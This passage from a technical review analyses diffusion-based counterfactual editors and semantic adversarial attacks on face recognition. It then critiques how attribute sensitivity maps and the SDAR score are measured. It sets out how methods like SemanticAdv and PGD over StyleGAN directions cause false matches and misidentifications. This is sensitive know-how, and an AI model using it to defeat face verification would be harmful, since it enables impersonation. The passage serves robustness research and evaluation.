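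The mask greatly reduces the number of attributes an edit changes. On CelebA smile edits, one-step estimates with strong guidance flipped the classifier's answer every time but changed 5.71 attributes on average. MaskDiME with the full masking method also flipped every answer, but changed only 2.78 attributes on average. It ran over 30 times as fast as DiME.

The newest of these editors, *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), edits a compressed code of the picture with a flow matching model. This relative of the diffusion model predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy code should move to become a clean picture. The classifier's gradient may push against that velocity, which can spoil the picture. CLEAR weakens the part of the push that directly opposes the velocity and keeps the part at right angles to it.

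Suppose the velocity is (1, 0) and the classifier pushes along (−0.28, 0.96). The cosine between them is −0.28. CLEAR divides its absolute value by 0.5, which gives 0.56, so it removes 56 per cent of the part of the push that opposes the velocity. This leaves about (−0.12, 0.96). If the classifier pushes along (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine's absolute value is above 0.5, so CLEAR removes all of the opposing part and leaves (0, 0.8).

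CLEAR also uses a mask, which covers the top 5 per cent of pixels for smile edits and the top 12 per cent for age edits, plus a margin. It copies the original photograph exactly outside the final mask. Zeng and colleagues report that CLEAR runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

They also compare it with other editors on the same CelebA-HQ tasks. RCSB confines each edit to a fixed region. ECED, from *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), uses a visual explanation to find the region that influences the classifier, then restricts an adversarial attack to that region. LDCE-txt and TiME use text to guide their edits. A dash means the comparison gives no flip rate.

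| Editor | Smile: flip rate (%) | Smile: MNAC | Smile: CD | Age: flip rate (%) | Age: MNAC | Age: CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 97.0 | 2.10 | 4.29 |
| ACE (sparser version) | at least 95 | 1.56 | 2.61 | at least 95 | 1.53 | 5.40 |
| LDCE-txt | – | 2.44 | 1.68 | – | 2.12 | 4.02 |
| TiME | 97.1 | 2.97 | 2.32 | 89.9 | 4.19 | 4.29 |
| RCSB | 98.9 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 99.4 | 1.47 | 5.16 |
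| ECED | – | 1.32 | 5.08 | – | 0.84 | 4.93 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 99.6 | 1.82 | 4.67 |
| CLEAR | 99.6 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 100.0 | 1.38 | 4.94 |

CLEAR changes far fewer attributes than DiME, as measured by MNAC, but its CD is worse on both tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest that their own editor's CD is slightly raised because it confines the edit to a small area. This explanation would make sense for all the masked editors, since an edit limited to the mouth can't reproduce correlations with the rest of the face.

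ECED has the best MNAC for age, but its average of 0.84 is suspiciously low. An edit can't change a fraction of an attribute, so at least 16 per cent of ECED's age edits must have changed no attribute that the oracle could detect, not even "young". If those edits still flipped the age classifier, they may have revealed real errors, or they may be closer to pixel attacks, with no change that a person could name.

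The newer editors also seem to produce more realistic pictures, but the usual measure exaggerates the gain. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and lower is better. For smile edits, CLEAR has an FID of 2.18 and DiME has 18.1. Jeanneret and colleagues had warned that FID favours edits that leave most pixels alone, because the edited faces are compared with the photographs they came from. Their alternative, sFID, compares edited versions of half the photographs with the originals in the other half. The gap is smaller on sFID, where CLEAR has 17.4 and DiME has 27.7.

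The masks are a problem for a developer looking for unknown weaknesses, because the tester has to decide beforehand how much of the face may change. A limit of five per cent of the pixels is enough for editing a mouth, but not for editing pale skin, which covers the whole face. If a smile classifier depended on skin tone, a test with these settings would probably miss it.

The target models have changed much less than the editors. CLEAR's face experiments still use the same architecture, DenseNet-121, and the same two tasks as DiME did in 2022. One exception is *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which edits faces to change the output of a model that predicts age as a number. It compares an editor that works on pixels with one that works on a latent code. The latent-code editor was more convincing at making an old person look young, but the result looked less like the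 same person.

### Diffusion editors guided by text

DiME's diffusion model needs no labels, but it needs photographs similar to those the target classifier was trained on, while an editor built on a general text-to-image model doesn't. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) presents this as the main advantage of LDCE-txt. When LDCE-txt edited faces towards "smiling" or a different age, it added or removed wrinkles, dimples and bags under the eyes. CelebA has a label for bags under the eyes but none for wrinkles or dimples, so AttGAN trained on CelebA couldn't have edited wrinkles or dimples separately.

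Testers can also use text to ask for a specific change, as Kazimi and colleagues did with hairbands and makeup. But a wider range of edits can mean less control. TiME's age edits changed 4.19 attributes on average, the most of any editor in the table above. A face recognition network matched the edited face to the original person in only 79 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for MaskDiME and CLEAR.

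### What each approach asks of the tester

Unlike SIA, the newer methods need no labels for the attribute under test, but they differ in what they need instead:

| Approach | Labels for the tested attribute | Training for each new target model | Does the user have to suspect the attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA with AttGAN | yes | none | yes, and it must be on the editor's list |
| ZOOM | no | none | yes, but any phrase will do |
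| StylEx | no | a new StyleGAN2, though on faces an ordinary one works almost as well | no, people name the changes afterwards |
| DiME, ACE, MaskDiME and CLEAR | no | none | no, but somebody has to spot the change in the pictures |

ZOOM suits a developer who already suspects, for example, that an age classifier reacts to freckles, because it gives a score for that attribute over many faces. Diffusion editors can reveal attributes the developer didn't suspect, but they produce edited pictures rather than a sensitivity map, and counting the changes automatically requires an attribute predictor, which needs labels. StylEx comes closest to both finding unsuspected attributes and measuring them, since each coordinate has a measurable effect and people can usually agree on a name for it. However, it can only find attributes that its generator has learned to generate.

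A developer could also use the methods one after the other. For example, after noticing the frown in ACE's pictures, they could type "frowning" into ZOOM and measure how much the age classifier's output changes across thousands of faces. The unprompted search that Wang and colleagues ran on a keypoint detector automates part of this process.

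## Which attributes do face recognition models depend on?

An attribute classifier is supposed to respond to at least one attribute, but a face recognition model should give the same answer whether or not a person wears glasses, smiles or has dyed their hair. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) tested three recognition models on five attributes and found them most vulnerable to changes in eyeglasses, followed by age and pose. Reported success rates are much higher for other attacks, but much of that success seems to come from changes that nobody would call attribute changes.

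### When is a match wrong?

For verification, a recognition model classifies two photographs as showing the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance is 0 for identical embeddings and about 2 for unrelated ones.

Developers choose the threshold by its false positive rate, the share of pairs of strangers that the model accepts. For one network that Qiu and colleagues attacked, a threshold of 1.24 accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000, and a threshold of 0.60 accepts one in 10,000. The stricter threshold also rejects more genuine pairs, so the network's accuracy falls from 98.8 to 92.8 per cent. (The paper calls the measure an L2 distance, without the square. But some of its thresholds are above 1.41, and as plain distances these would accept most pairs of strangers.)

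An attacker can edit a photograph of Alice to cause two kinds of error, and the edit must meet a different condition for each. In a false match, the model accepts the edited photograph as Becky, which is wrong as long as the face hasn't come to look like Becky's. Failing to recognise Alice counts as an error, called a missed match, only if the face is still recognisably hers.

### Blending two versions of a face

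Qiu and colleagues designed their attack, SemanticAdv, to cause false matches. They drew 1,280 people from CelebA, paired each with a target person, and attacked four recognition networks. They used StarGAN to add or remove one of 17 attributes at a time. They chose these attributes, most of which concern facial expression or hair colour, because changing them should leave the person's identity intact.

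The attack doesn't use StarGAN's edited picture directly. Inside StarGAN, an encoder turns the photograph and the requested attributes into a feature map, a grid of numbers from which a decoder draws the face. SemanticAdv computes one feature map for the original attributes and one for the edited attributes, then mixes them:

$$f^* = \beta \odot f_{\text{orig}} + (1 - \beta) \odot f_{\text{edit}}$$

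The tensor $\beta$ holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the feature map, and $\odot$ means that each weight multiplies its own number. If a position holds 2.0 in the original map and 6.0 in the edited one, a weight of 0.75 gives 3.0. The decoder draws a face $x^*$ from the mixture, and the attack adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

$$L = \max\left(\kappa,\ d(x^*, x_{\text{target}})\right) + \lambda L_{\text{smooth}}$$

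The first term is the distance between the embeddings of the new face and the target person. It stops falling at the threshold $\kappa$, because the model already accepts the pair at that distance. The second term penalises differences between neighbouring weights, which discourages fine-grained noise.

This gives the attack far more freedom than an attribute slider does. In StarGAN's standard design, a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels produces a feature map of 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers each, so $\beta$ has 200,704 weights, compared with 37,632 pixel values in the photograph. The weights still can't produce every possible picture, because each mixed number has to lie between its original and edited values.

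### What the plain edit does by itself

Qiu and colleagues also measured how often StarGAN's ordinary edits produced a false match, before any search for a mixture. The lenient threshold in this table has a false positive rate of one in 1,000, and the strict one has one in 10,000. Two of the networks were trained with a softmax loss and two with a cosine loss. All figures are success rates in per cent.

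| Recognition network | Plain edit, best of 17 attributes, lenient | Mixture, average of 17, lenient | Mixture, average of 17, strict | Mixture works with all 17, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 0.16 | 98.98 | 83.53 | 33.59 |
| ResNet-101, softmax | 0.08 | 99.29 | 76.64 | 19.84 |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 0.16 | 99.97 | 95.57 | 67.03 |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 0.31 | 99.99 | 91.13 | 48.67 |

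The plain edits almost never worked. The highest success rate, 0.31 per cent, was four people out of 1,280, even though each person had 17 chances. A threshold that accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000 would, on average, accept about one of these 1,280 pairs without any edit. On the network with four successes, three faces already matched their targets when StarGAN redrew them without changing any attribute. At the strict threshold, no plain edit succeeded on any network.

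Searching over the strength of the edit didn't help either. When the attack could adjust only one number, which moved the attribute vector between its original and edited values, it reached the same four rates as the plain edits. Qiu and colleagues conclude that SemanticAdv succeeds because of the optimised mixture. "Pale skin" is therefore a poor description of why an attack with that label worked, since the edit supplied material for the mixture but didn't fool the model on its own.

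This control only tests for false matches with a chosen person. Nobody would expect glasses to make the model mistake Alice for Becky in particular, but they might still stop it from recognising Alice, which the experiment doesn't test.

The evidence on what the mixtures contain is mixed. At the strict threshold, faces that fooled one network fooled another in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. If all four networks depended strongly on skin tone, the same pale face should fool several of them more often. Transfer is also less likely because the loss stops falling once a face just passes the attacked network's threshold. But the mixtures don't behave exactly like pixel noise added to an edited face. At the lenient threshold, mixtures made against the softmax ResNet-101 fooled the other three networks in 11 to 24 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 15 per cent when Qiu and colleagues edited the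 face first and then ran a Carlini–Wagner pixel attack on it.

They also showed 77 people an original photograph and an attacked version for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. The viewers chose the attacked face in 45 per cent of trials at the lenient threshold and in 39 per cent at a threshold even stricter than the one in the table. Viewers who couldn't tell the difference would choose it 50 per cent of the time. The viewers were not asked whether the two pictures showed the same person.

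### Success by attribute

At the lenient threshold, the mixture succeeds almost every time with each of the 17 attributes, so a sensitivity map would show little difference between them. At the strict threshold, it succeeds less than half the time with some attributes, including "mouth slightly open" and "arched eyebrows", while its success rate drops much less with pale skin and eyeglasses.

Qiu and colleagues infer that the networks are more robust to local changes of shape, such as an open mouth, than to changes of colour or of the whole face. The mixture could explain this more simply, as it could for keypoint detectors, because an edit that changes more of the face lets the attack alter more of the image.

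Eyeglasses and pale skin edits work well against both kinds of model, and arched eyebrow edits work badly, which supports this second explanation. There is little reason to expect a detector that finds eye corners and a network that tells people apart to share a weakness to pale skin. But StarGAN makes the edits used against both, and the amount of the picture it changes for each attribute would affect both in the same way.

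### Five directions with separate limits

Pérez and colleagues' attack adjusts only five numbers instead of about 200,000. Each number sets how far to move in StyleGAN's latent space along one of five directions taken from InterFaceGAN: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. The resulting faces differ from the original only by a combination of these five edits, apart from side effects in the editor.

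The same latent distance can be a small change for one attribute and a large change for another, so each attribute has its own limit $\epsilon_i$. Pérez and colleagues set the limits by looking at many generated faces and judging how far they could move before the person seemed to change. The limits are 0.2 for gender, 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, and 0.8 for smile. The moves $\delta_i$ must also satisfy a joint limit:

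$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\epsilon_i^2} \le 1$$

The allowed edits form an ellipsoid that is long in the smile direction and short in the gender direction. Suppose the attack moves a face by 0.4 towards eyeglasses, 0.2 in age and 0.32 in smile. Dividing each change by its attribute's limit and squaring the result gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16. These add up to 0.96, just under the maximum of 1, so the edit is allowed. An attack that uses the whole limit for eyeglasses can't change any other attribute.

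The search uses PGD, projected onto the ellipsoid, with ten steps and ten random restarts. In a separate check, doubling both lowered ArcFace's accuracy only from 84.5 to 83.0 per cent, so this search is probably close to the best PGD can do here.

The task is identification instead of verification. Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 faces, treated each as a different person, and attacked 5,000 of them. The recognition model compares an edited face with all 100,000 originals and picks the closest. An attack succeeds if somebody else's face is closer than the person's own. They tested ArcFace and two versions of a model called FaceNet, trained on different collections of photographs. The table gives the share of people whom the attack caused the model to misidentify, in per cent:

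| Attributes the attack may change | ArcFace | FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace | FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 4.4 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Age | 1.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Pose | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Smile | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| All five together | 15.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 |

Editing eyeglasses alone causes errors for 4 to 14 per cent of people, at least twice the rate for any other single attribute. Combining attributes also matters, especially for ArcFace. Its error rates for the five attributes edited separately add up to 6.2 per cent, but editing them together produces a rate of 15.1 per cent, even though the attributes have to share one limit.

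These rates depend on the size of the gallery, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a similar face. Accuracy under attack fell from around 85 per cent with 5,000 faces to around 70 per cent with a million. Rates for a system that searches a national database therefore would not apply directly to a phone that checks for one owner. Some of the errors with the larger galleries may also be reasonable, because a million random StyleGAN codes may not produce a million people whom a human could tell apart.

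### Ranking the attributes

Pérez and colleagues also ranked the attributes by how much of the joint attack's allowance each one used. In the example above, eyeglasses account for 0.64 of the 0.96 used, or 67 per cent, while age and smile account for 17 per cent each. The face moved further along the smile direction than the age direction, but smile has a looser limit, so each unit of movement along it uses less of the allowance.

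Each successful attack counts as a set of votes for the attributes, weighted by these shares. Before each place in the ranking is assigned, Friedman's test checks whether the remaining attributes differ by more than chance would explain. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then compares each attribute with the next one down. It ranks the differences between their shares on each face from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, then adds up the ranks separately for the faces where each attribute leads. If eyeglasses lead pose by 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 on four faces and trail by 0.05 on a fifth, the totals are 14 and 1. A similar imbalance over hundreds of faces would be very unlikely if the two attributes were equally important.

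ArcFace depends most on eyeglasses, followed by pose, age, smile and gender, and the test separates each attribute from the next. Both versions of FaceNet also depend most on eyeglasses, followed by age, pose, gender and smile, but the test can't separate the last three. Eyeglasses is the only attribute with the same rank in all three models, and that rank is clearly supported in each.

Pérez and colleagues note that people also have trouble recognising someone who has just started or stopped wearing glasses. They suggest storing one photograph with glasses and one without, or asking people to take their glasses off, but say both are inconvenient. Age edits are less reliable evidence because StyleGAN produces worse images as faces become more childlike. Some failures under pose edits also come from visible flaws that StyleGAN introduces at extreme angles.

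### How far the limits decide the ranking

Smile and gender both rank low, but their low ranks don't mean the same thing. Suppose the loss rises at a steady rate $g_i$ as the face moves along direction $i$. Each attribute's share of the most damaging edit inside the ellipsoid is then proportional to $(\epsilon_i g_i)^2$. Doubling an attribute's limit $\epsilon_i$ therefore quadruples its share relative to the others, even though the model hasn't changed.

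If a model were equally sensitive to all five directions, smile would get 2.56 times as large a share as eyeglasses, because its limit is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Smile still comes fourth or fifth, which is good evidence that smiles have little effect on these models. Gender, with its limit of 0.2, would get only 0.16 times the share of eyeglasses. It would have to affect the model 2.5 times as strongly per unit of distance to get an equal share. The tight limit is sensible, since a larger change would make the face look like another person. But a developer can then conclude from the result only that small gender edits are harmless, not that the model has low sensitivity to gender.

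A second attack, FAB, gave similar results. It looks for the smallest edit that causes an error and doesn't have to stay inside the ellipsoid. It succeeded on all 5,000 faces. Gender ranked first for ArcFace and one version of FaceNet, and smile again ranked last for all three models. Pérez and colleagues interpret the FAB ranking as showing what the models rely on to tell people apart, which may reasonably include gender.

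But FAB's ranking is weaker evidence than PGD's. FAB found only three errors for ArcFace inside the ellipsoid, where PGD had found 753, so it often misses the smallest edit. Its average edit for ArcFace was also about three times the allowed size, and many of the resulting faces no longer look like the same person. When FAB could change only gender, it needed an average of 28.9 times the allowed size to fool ArcFace, which is hard to reconcile with gender ranking first in the joint attack. Pérez and colleagues don't consider the single-attribute version of FAB reliable.

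The overall error rates also depend on the limits. ArcFace's accuracy under PGD rose to 98.3 per cent when the researchers shrank the whole ellipsoid to a quarter of its size, and fell to 4.1 per cent when they made it eight times as large. The results therefore depend on the researchers' own judgement of when a face stops being the same person, which they didn't check with independent viewers.

### What certification guarantees

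If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Certification tries to rule out every possible attack up to a certain size. Pérez and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's answer for one face with its average answer over many random edits of that face:

$$g(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)}\left[F(w + V^\top z)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the face's latent code, $V$ holds the five attribute directions, and $z$ is a random edit with covariance $\Sigma$. $F$ draws the edited face and returns the recognition model's probability for each person. If the most likely person has an average probability of $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every edit $\delta$ that satisfies

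$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 1.28. If the random edits have a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, the guarantee covers all edits up to a distance of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. That includes every gender edit within the limit of 0.2, but not all the eyeglasses edits within the limit of 0.5.

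The guarantee holds for any attack, including ones nobody has invented, but it covers only edits along the five directions. It also applies only to the smoothed model $g$, not to a system that compares a single photograph with its database. To benefit from the guarantee, the operator would have to find a latent code for each incoming photograph, generate many random variants with StyleGAN, and average the answers. Pérez and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10,000 random edits per face, accepting a 0.1 per cent risk of error, and certified only 500 faces because of the computation required.

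Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues report an average certified distance of 0.67 for ArcFace with equal random edits in all directions, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, the 2023 workshop version of the paper. The averages for the two versions of FaceNet were 0.58 and 0.53, so the models rank in the same order as under both attacks. When the random edits followed the shape of the ellipsoid, the averages fell to 0.56, 0.49 and 0.44, measured as the radius of a ball with the same volume. They suggest that this shape may have been a poor choice.

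Low certified accuracy inside the ellipsoid doesn't prove that stronger attacks can fool the models, though both versions of the paper call it remarkably low and treat it as proof. A missing certificate means only that the averaged probabilities were too close together for the formula to rule out an error, and there may be no edit that causes one. The certificates also don't show whether the original, unsmoothed models can be fooled.

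### Choosing the attribute for each face

Two later attacks choose attributes separately for each face, so their choices could in principle reveal what a model depends on. In *Adv-Attribute*, Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022) use StyleGAN to edit five attributes: smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, pale skin and blur. At each step, the attack updates whichever attribute brings the face closest to the target person. They tuned the attack on two recognition models and tested it on a third, where it produced false matches in 32 to 50 per cent of cases.

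Without the step that chooses the attribute, the attack's success rates were only 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points lower. The attack also adds noise to each attribute's direction in latent space, with 512 adjustable numbers per attribute. As with SemanticAdv, a success labelled "moustache" may be due more to the added pattern than to the moustache. Jia and colleagues chart how often the attack selected each attribute, but the frequencies vary from face to face, so they don't give a general ranking of attributes.

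The choice of attribute seems to matter more in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (Khedr, Xiong and He, 2023). Its method, SAA-StarGAN, first finds the attributes that most affect the recognition model's output for a given face. Faces edited to fool FaceNet produced false matches on nine other networks in 32 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 10 to 36 per cent for SemanticAdv. The two methods also mix features differently, so the gap isn't due to the choice of attribute alone. In a closer comparison, the same procedure with randomly chosen attributes had an average success rate for false matches that was 13 to 30 percentage points lower.

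This suggests that attributes differ in how strongly they affect recognition of a particular face. Missed matches are harder to interpret, however, because the method can choose from all 40 CelebA attributes, including perceived gender, age and nose shape. The attribute that shifts an embedding furthest may also make the person hardest for anybody to recognise, in which case the model is right to reject the match.

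The first step of SAA-StarGAN may be more useful to a developer than the attack. It changes one attribute at a time with StarGAN and measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after, with no optimised mixture or noise. If the similarity stays at 0.95 after a change of hair colour but falls to 0.60 after glasses are added, the glasses matter more for that face. Averaging each attribute's scores over the 5,000 people in the experiment would give a sensitivity map for face recognition with 40 bars, but Khedr and colleagues used the scores only to choose edits and didn't publish an overall ranking.

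## What does a bar in a sensitivity map measure?

The rankings so far use three different quantities. SIA measures how far an attribute's value moved during the attack. ZOOM measures how much the target model's predicted probability changed when the search edited that attribute alone. Pérez and colleagues measure each attribute's share of the attack's energy, which is the squared distance moved relative to that attribute's limit. The papers call all three quantities sensitivity, but these quantities can produce very different charts for the same model.

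### Three charts for one model

The following example is an original calculation and doesn't come from the papers. Suppose a model's score $z$ depends on two attributes:

$$\Delta z = 3\,\Delta a_1 + 0.3\,\Delta a_2$$

The logistic function turns $z$ into a probability of "yes", which starts at 0.5 for the face under attack. The correct answer is "no", so the attacker tries to raise this probability. The model depends ten times as strongly on attribute 1, so a developer would expect that attribute to have a much taller bar.

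SIA moves each attribute by a fixed step of 0.25/255 in whichever direction raises the loss. In this model that direction never changes, so after 200 steps both attributes have moved by 200 × 0.25/255 = 0.196, and their bars are equal.

The same two moves have very different effects on the probability. Moving attribute 1 alone raises it by 0.143, from 0.5 to 0.643. Moving attribute 2 alone raises it by 0.015, from 0.5 to 0.515. These increases are about 91 and 9 per cent of their sum.

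The attack by Pérez and colleagues uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, so it puts most of its energy into attribute 1. Each attribute's share is proportional to the square of its weight times its limit. The result therefore depends on the limits, and the last row of this table uses the values Pérez and colleagues chose, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile.

| Measure | Attribute 1, weight 3 (%) | Attribute 2, weight 0.3 (%) |
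|---|---|---|
| Distance under sign steps | 50 | 50 |
| Change in probability, one attribute at a time | 91 | 9 |
| Share of energy, equal limits | 99 | 1 |
| Share of energy, limits of 0.2 and 0.8 | 86 | 14 |

### What the distance records

With sign steps, a distance bar measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction. If it points towards adding the attribute in a share $q$ of the steps, and the value never reaches the edge of its range, the attribute moves by about $(2q - 1) \times 0.196$. The distance is 0.196 if the direction never changes and 0.098 if it is the same in three quarters of the steps, whatever the gradient's size. An attribute whose gradient changes direction at random still ends up about 0.011 from its starting point on average, because random steps rarely cancel exactly.

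In a real network, the strength of an effect still has some influence on the height of its bar. The gradient for one attribute depends on the other attributes and on the pixels, all of which change during the search, and a strong effect is more likely than a weak one to keep its direction as they change. This may be why SIA's map for the perceived-gender classifier looks sensible, with lipstick and beards at the top. But a bar's height can't be converted into a strength. Lipstick's bar is about 4.5 times as tall as the one for smiling, but lipstick's effect on the classifier's output could be twice or a hundred times as large.

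Luo and colleagues found the same top attributes when they attacked the gender classifier by editing one attribute at a time. That comparison can't reveal this problem, because both maps measure distance.

### Attributes that can move only one way

SIA starts every attribute at 0 or 1 and keeps it between those two numbers, so the attack can only add an absent attribute or weaken a present one. A bar's height therefore depends on how common the attribute is in the test photographs.

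Suppose a tester runs SIA on 50 women and 50 men. Lipstick appears on 45 of the women and none of the men, and bangs on 10 women and 5 men. A perceived-gender classifier treats both attributes as evidence for "woman", and the gradients never change direction. On a woman's face the attack tries to remove both, and on a man's face it tries to add both:

| Attribute | Women it can move | Men it can move | Average distance |
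|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 45 who wear it | 50 who don't | 0.95 × 0.196 = 0.186 |
| Bangs | 10 who have them | 45 who don't | 0.55 × 0.196 = 0.108 |

Lipstick gets the taller bar because the bars here measure how often an attribute and the correct answer go together in the test photographs. The classifier's weights don't enter the calculation, so the result would be the same if the classifier depended ten times as strongly on bangs. Lipstick and beards go together with gender in pictures of celebrities, so some of the height of their bars in the published map may come from CelebA itself.

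The effect can be larger when the classifier's own label is rare. In CelebA's training set, according to Luo and colleagues, 6.46 per cent of faces have eyeglasses and 15.17 per cent have bangs. An attack on an eyeglasses classifier therefore mostly has to make it predict glasses on faces that have none. If bangs raise the classifier's score for glasses, the attack adds bangs, which it can do on most faces. If bangs lower the score, the attack has to remove them, but most faces have none. Assuming that bangs are equally common with and without glasses, the bar would be 0.157 in the first case and 0.039 in the second, although the classifier depends on bangs equally strongly in both.

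ZOOM doesn't have this restriction. It can make each edit in either direction, so it can thin a person's eyebrows even if they aren't bushy.

### Problems with the other two measures

A change in probability is closer to what a developer wants to know, but a probability can't rise above 1. In the two-attribute example, suppose the attack may move each attribute by 2 instead of 0.196. Attribute 1 then raises the probability from 0.5 to nearly 1, while attribute 2 raises it to 0.65. Their shares become 77 and 23 per cent. If the attack may move each attribute by 20, each raises the probability almost to 1 and the bars are nearly equal. A ZOOM map made with very strong edits can therefore hide differences that one made with weaker edits would show.

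The change also depends on the model's starting probability. Lowering attribute 1 by 0.196 changed a probability of 0.5 by 0.143, but it would have changed a probability of 0.99 by only 0.008. With small edits, the average over many faces mostly reflects the faces whose starting probability was near 0.5.

SIA and ZOOM average over every face, but Pérez and colleagues' energy measure ranks the attributes using only successful attacks. For ArcFace, the attack succeeded on 753 of 5,000 people, so the ranking describes only that 15 per cent. If an attribute matters a great deal for the other 85 per cent, but not quite enough to cause an error, that effect does not count towards the ranking.

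A high energy share also doesn't mean an attribute causes many errors by itself. Pose ranks above age for ArcFace, but editing age alone caused more errors than editing pose alone. Pose may contribute more when the attack combines it with other edits. Pérez and colleagues regard their single-attribute results as support for the ranking, and in both, eyeglasses do come first and smile and gender come last.

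The choice of attack matters as well. With the same energy measure, gender came last for ArcFace under PGD and first under FAB, whose edits may turn the face into somebody else's. (The formula that Pérez and colleagues print divides each attribute's energy by the size of the whole edit instead of the square of that size. If their code does the same, an edit three times as large gets three times the weight, so FAB's ranking gives the most weight to the faces that changed most.)

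### Dividing by the sum

Luo and colleagues divide each sensitivity by the sum of all of them, so their charts show the ratio between any two sensitivities but not their absolute size. A classifier with sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same chart as one with 0.18 and 0.09. If a developer retrained a model and every sensitivity fell by half, the chart wouldn't change.

An attribute's share also depends on which other attributes are on the list. In ZOOM's chart of seven attributes for an eyeglasses classifier, the scale runs to 0.4. In a chart of 19 attributes in Luo's thesis, it runs to only 0.15. The bars in the second chart are shorter because more of them share the same total, so a developer can't compare bar heights across the two charts.

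Overlapping attributes cause a related problem. AttGAN has separate entries for black, blond and brown hair, and each looks unimportant in SIA's map for the perceived-gender classifier. Together they make up 13.6 per cent, nearly as much as beards. This sum somewhat overstates hair colour's importance, because changing brown hair to blond moves two values at once. But a list with a single entry for hair colour could have produced a noticeably different ranking.

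Publishing the undivided sensitivities next to the chart would solve the first problem but not the others, which come from the choice of attributes.

### One number for the whole map

Luo and colleagues also condense the map into a single score, the standard deviation of attribute robustness (SDAR). For a map with $L$ attributes, sensitivities $s_i$ and an average sensitivity $\bar{s}$, it is

$$\sigma_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(s_i - \bar{s}\right)^2}$$

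They reason that an unbiased model should be equally sensitive to every attribute, so a lower score means less bias. They computed it on 10,000 test images for an ordinary eyeglasses classifier and for three versions that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels:

| Attacked images used in training | SDAR, pixel budget 1.5/255 | SDAR, pixel budget 4/255 |
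|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1145 | 0.1419 |
| PGD | 0.0917 | 0.1270 |
| SPT | 0.0852 | 0.1253 |
| SIA | 0.0781 | 0.1056 |

Training on SIA's images lowered SDAR by 32 per cent at the smaller budget, more than either alternative. But a lower SDAR is hard to interpret as less bias, because a model that is equally sensitive to everything gets a perfect score of zero, even if any small edit can fool it. Suppose one classifier has a sensitivity of 0.19 to each of 15 attributes, and another has 0.01 to 14 of them and 0.05 to the last. The second is less sensitive to every attribute, yet its SDAR is 0.010, while the first's is 0. The model with weights of 3 and 0.3 would also score zero, because sign steps move both of its attributes equally far.

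The 32 per cent fall in the standard deviation could mean that the bars became more even, as Luo and colleagues interpret it, or that every sensitivity fell by about a third while the map kept its shape. Dividing the standard deviation by the average sensitivity would distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report the averages.

Some of the published values are also too large for the stated step size, which can't produce a standard deviation above 0.098. The value for the ordinary classifier is 0.1145, and all four values at the larger budget are above 0.098. The published values must therefore be on a different scale from the one the step size implies. Luo repeats the formula and the values in his thesis without mentioning any scaling.

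The SDAR of 0.1145 is more likely to come from attribute steps larger than the paper states than from sensitivities that were divided by their sum. If the eyeglasses map is about as uneven as the gender map, this SDAR implies an average distance of about 0.22, which is more than 200 steps of the stated size could cover. Division by the sum seems unlikely because the shares in the published gender map have a standard deviation of only 0.038. With 15 attributes, a standard deviation of 0.1145 would require one attribute to have about half of the total if the others were equal. The four models can still be compared with each other if the settings were the same for all of them.

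### Planting a bias to see whether the map shows it

Nobody knows the true sensitivities of an ordinary face classifier, so there is nothing to check its map against. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* describes a way around this, which is to train a classifier with a bias that the researchers put there themselves. For a perceived-age classifier, they selected 20,200 CelebA photographs in which bangs nearly always went with youth:

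| | Bangs | No bangs |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 10,000 | 100 |
| Not young | 100 | 10,000 |

A classifier that ignored age and labelled a face "young" whenever it had bangs would be right on 99 per cent of these photographs. An age classifier trained in the ordinary way is right on about 86 per cent of CelebA's test photographs, so bangs predict the label here much better than apparent age normally does, and training strongly favours using them.

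Bangs stood out both in ZOOM's map of this classifier and in a map the researchers made with AttGAN. The AttGAN map showed less sensitivity to the other attributes, which the researchers attribute to AttGAN separating attributes better than StyleGAN does. Dividing by the sum probably adds to this, since a taller bar for bangs leaves less for the others.

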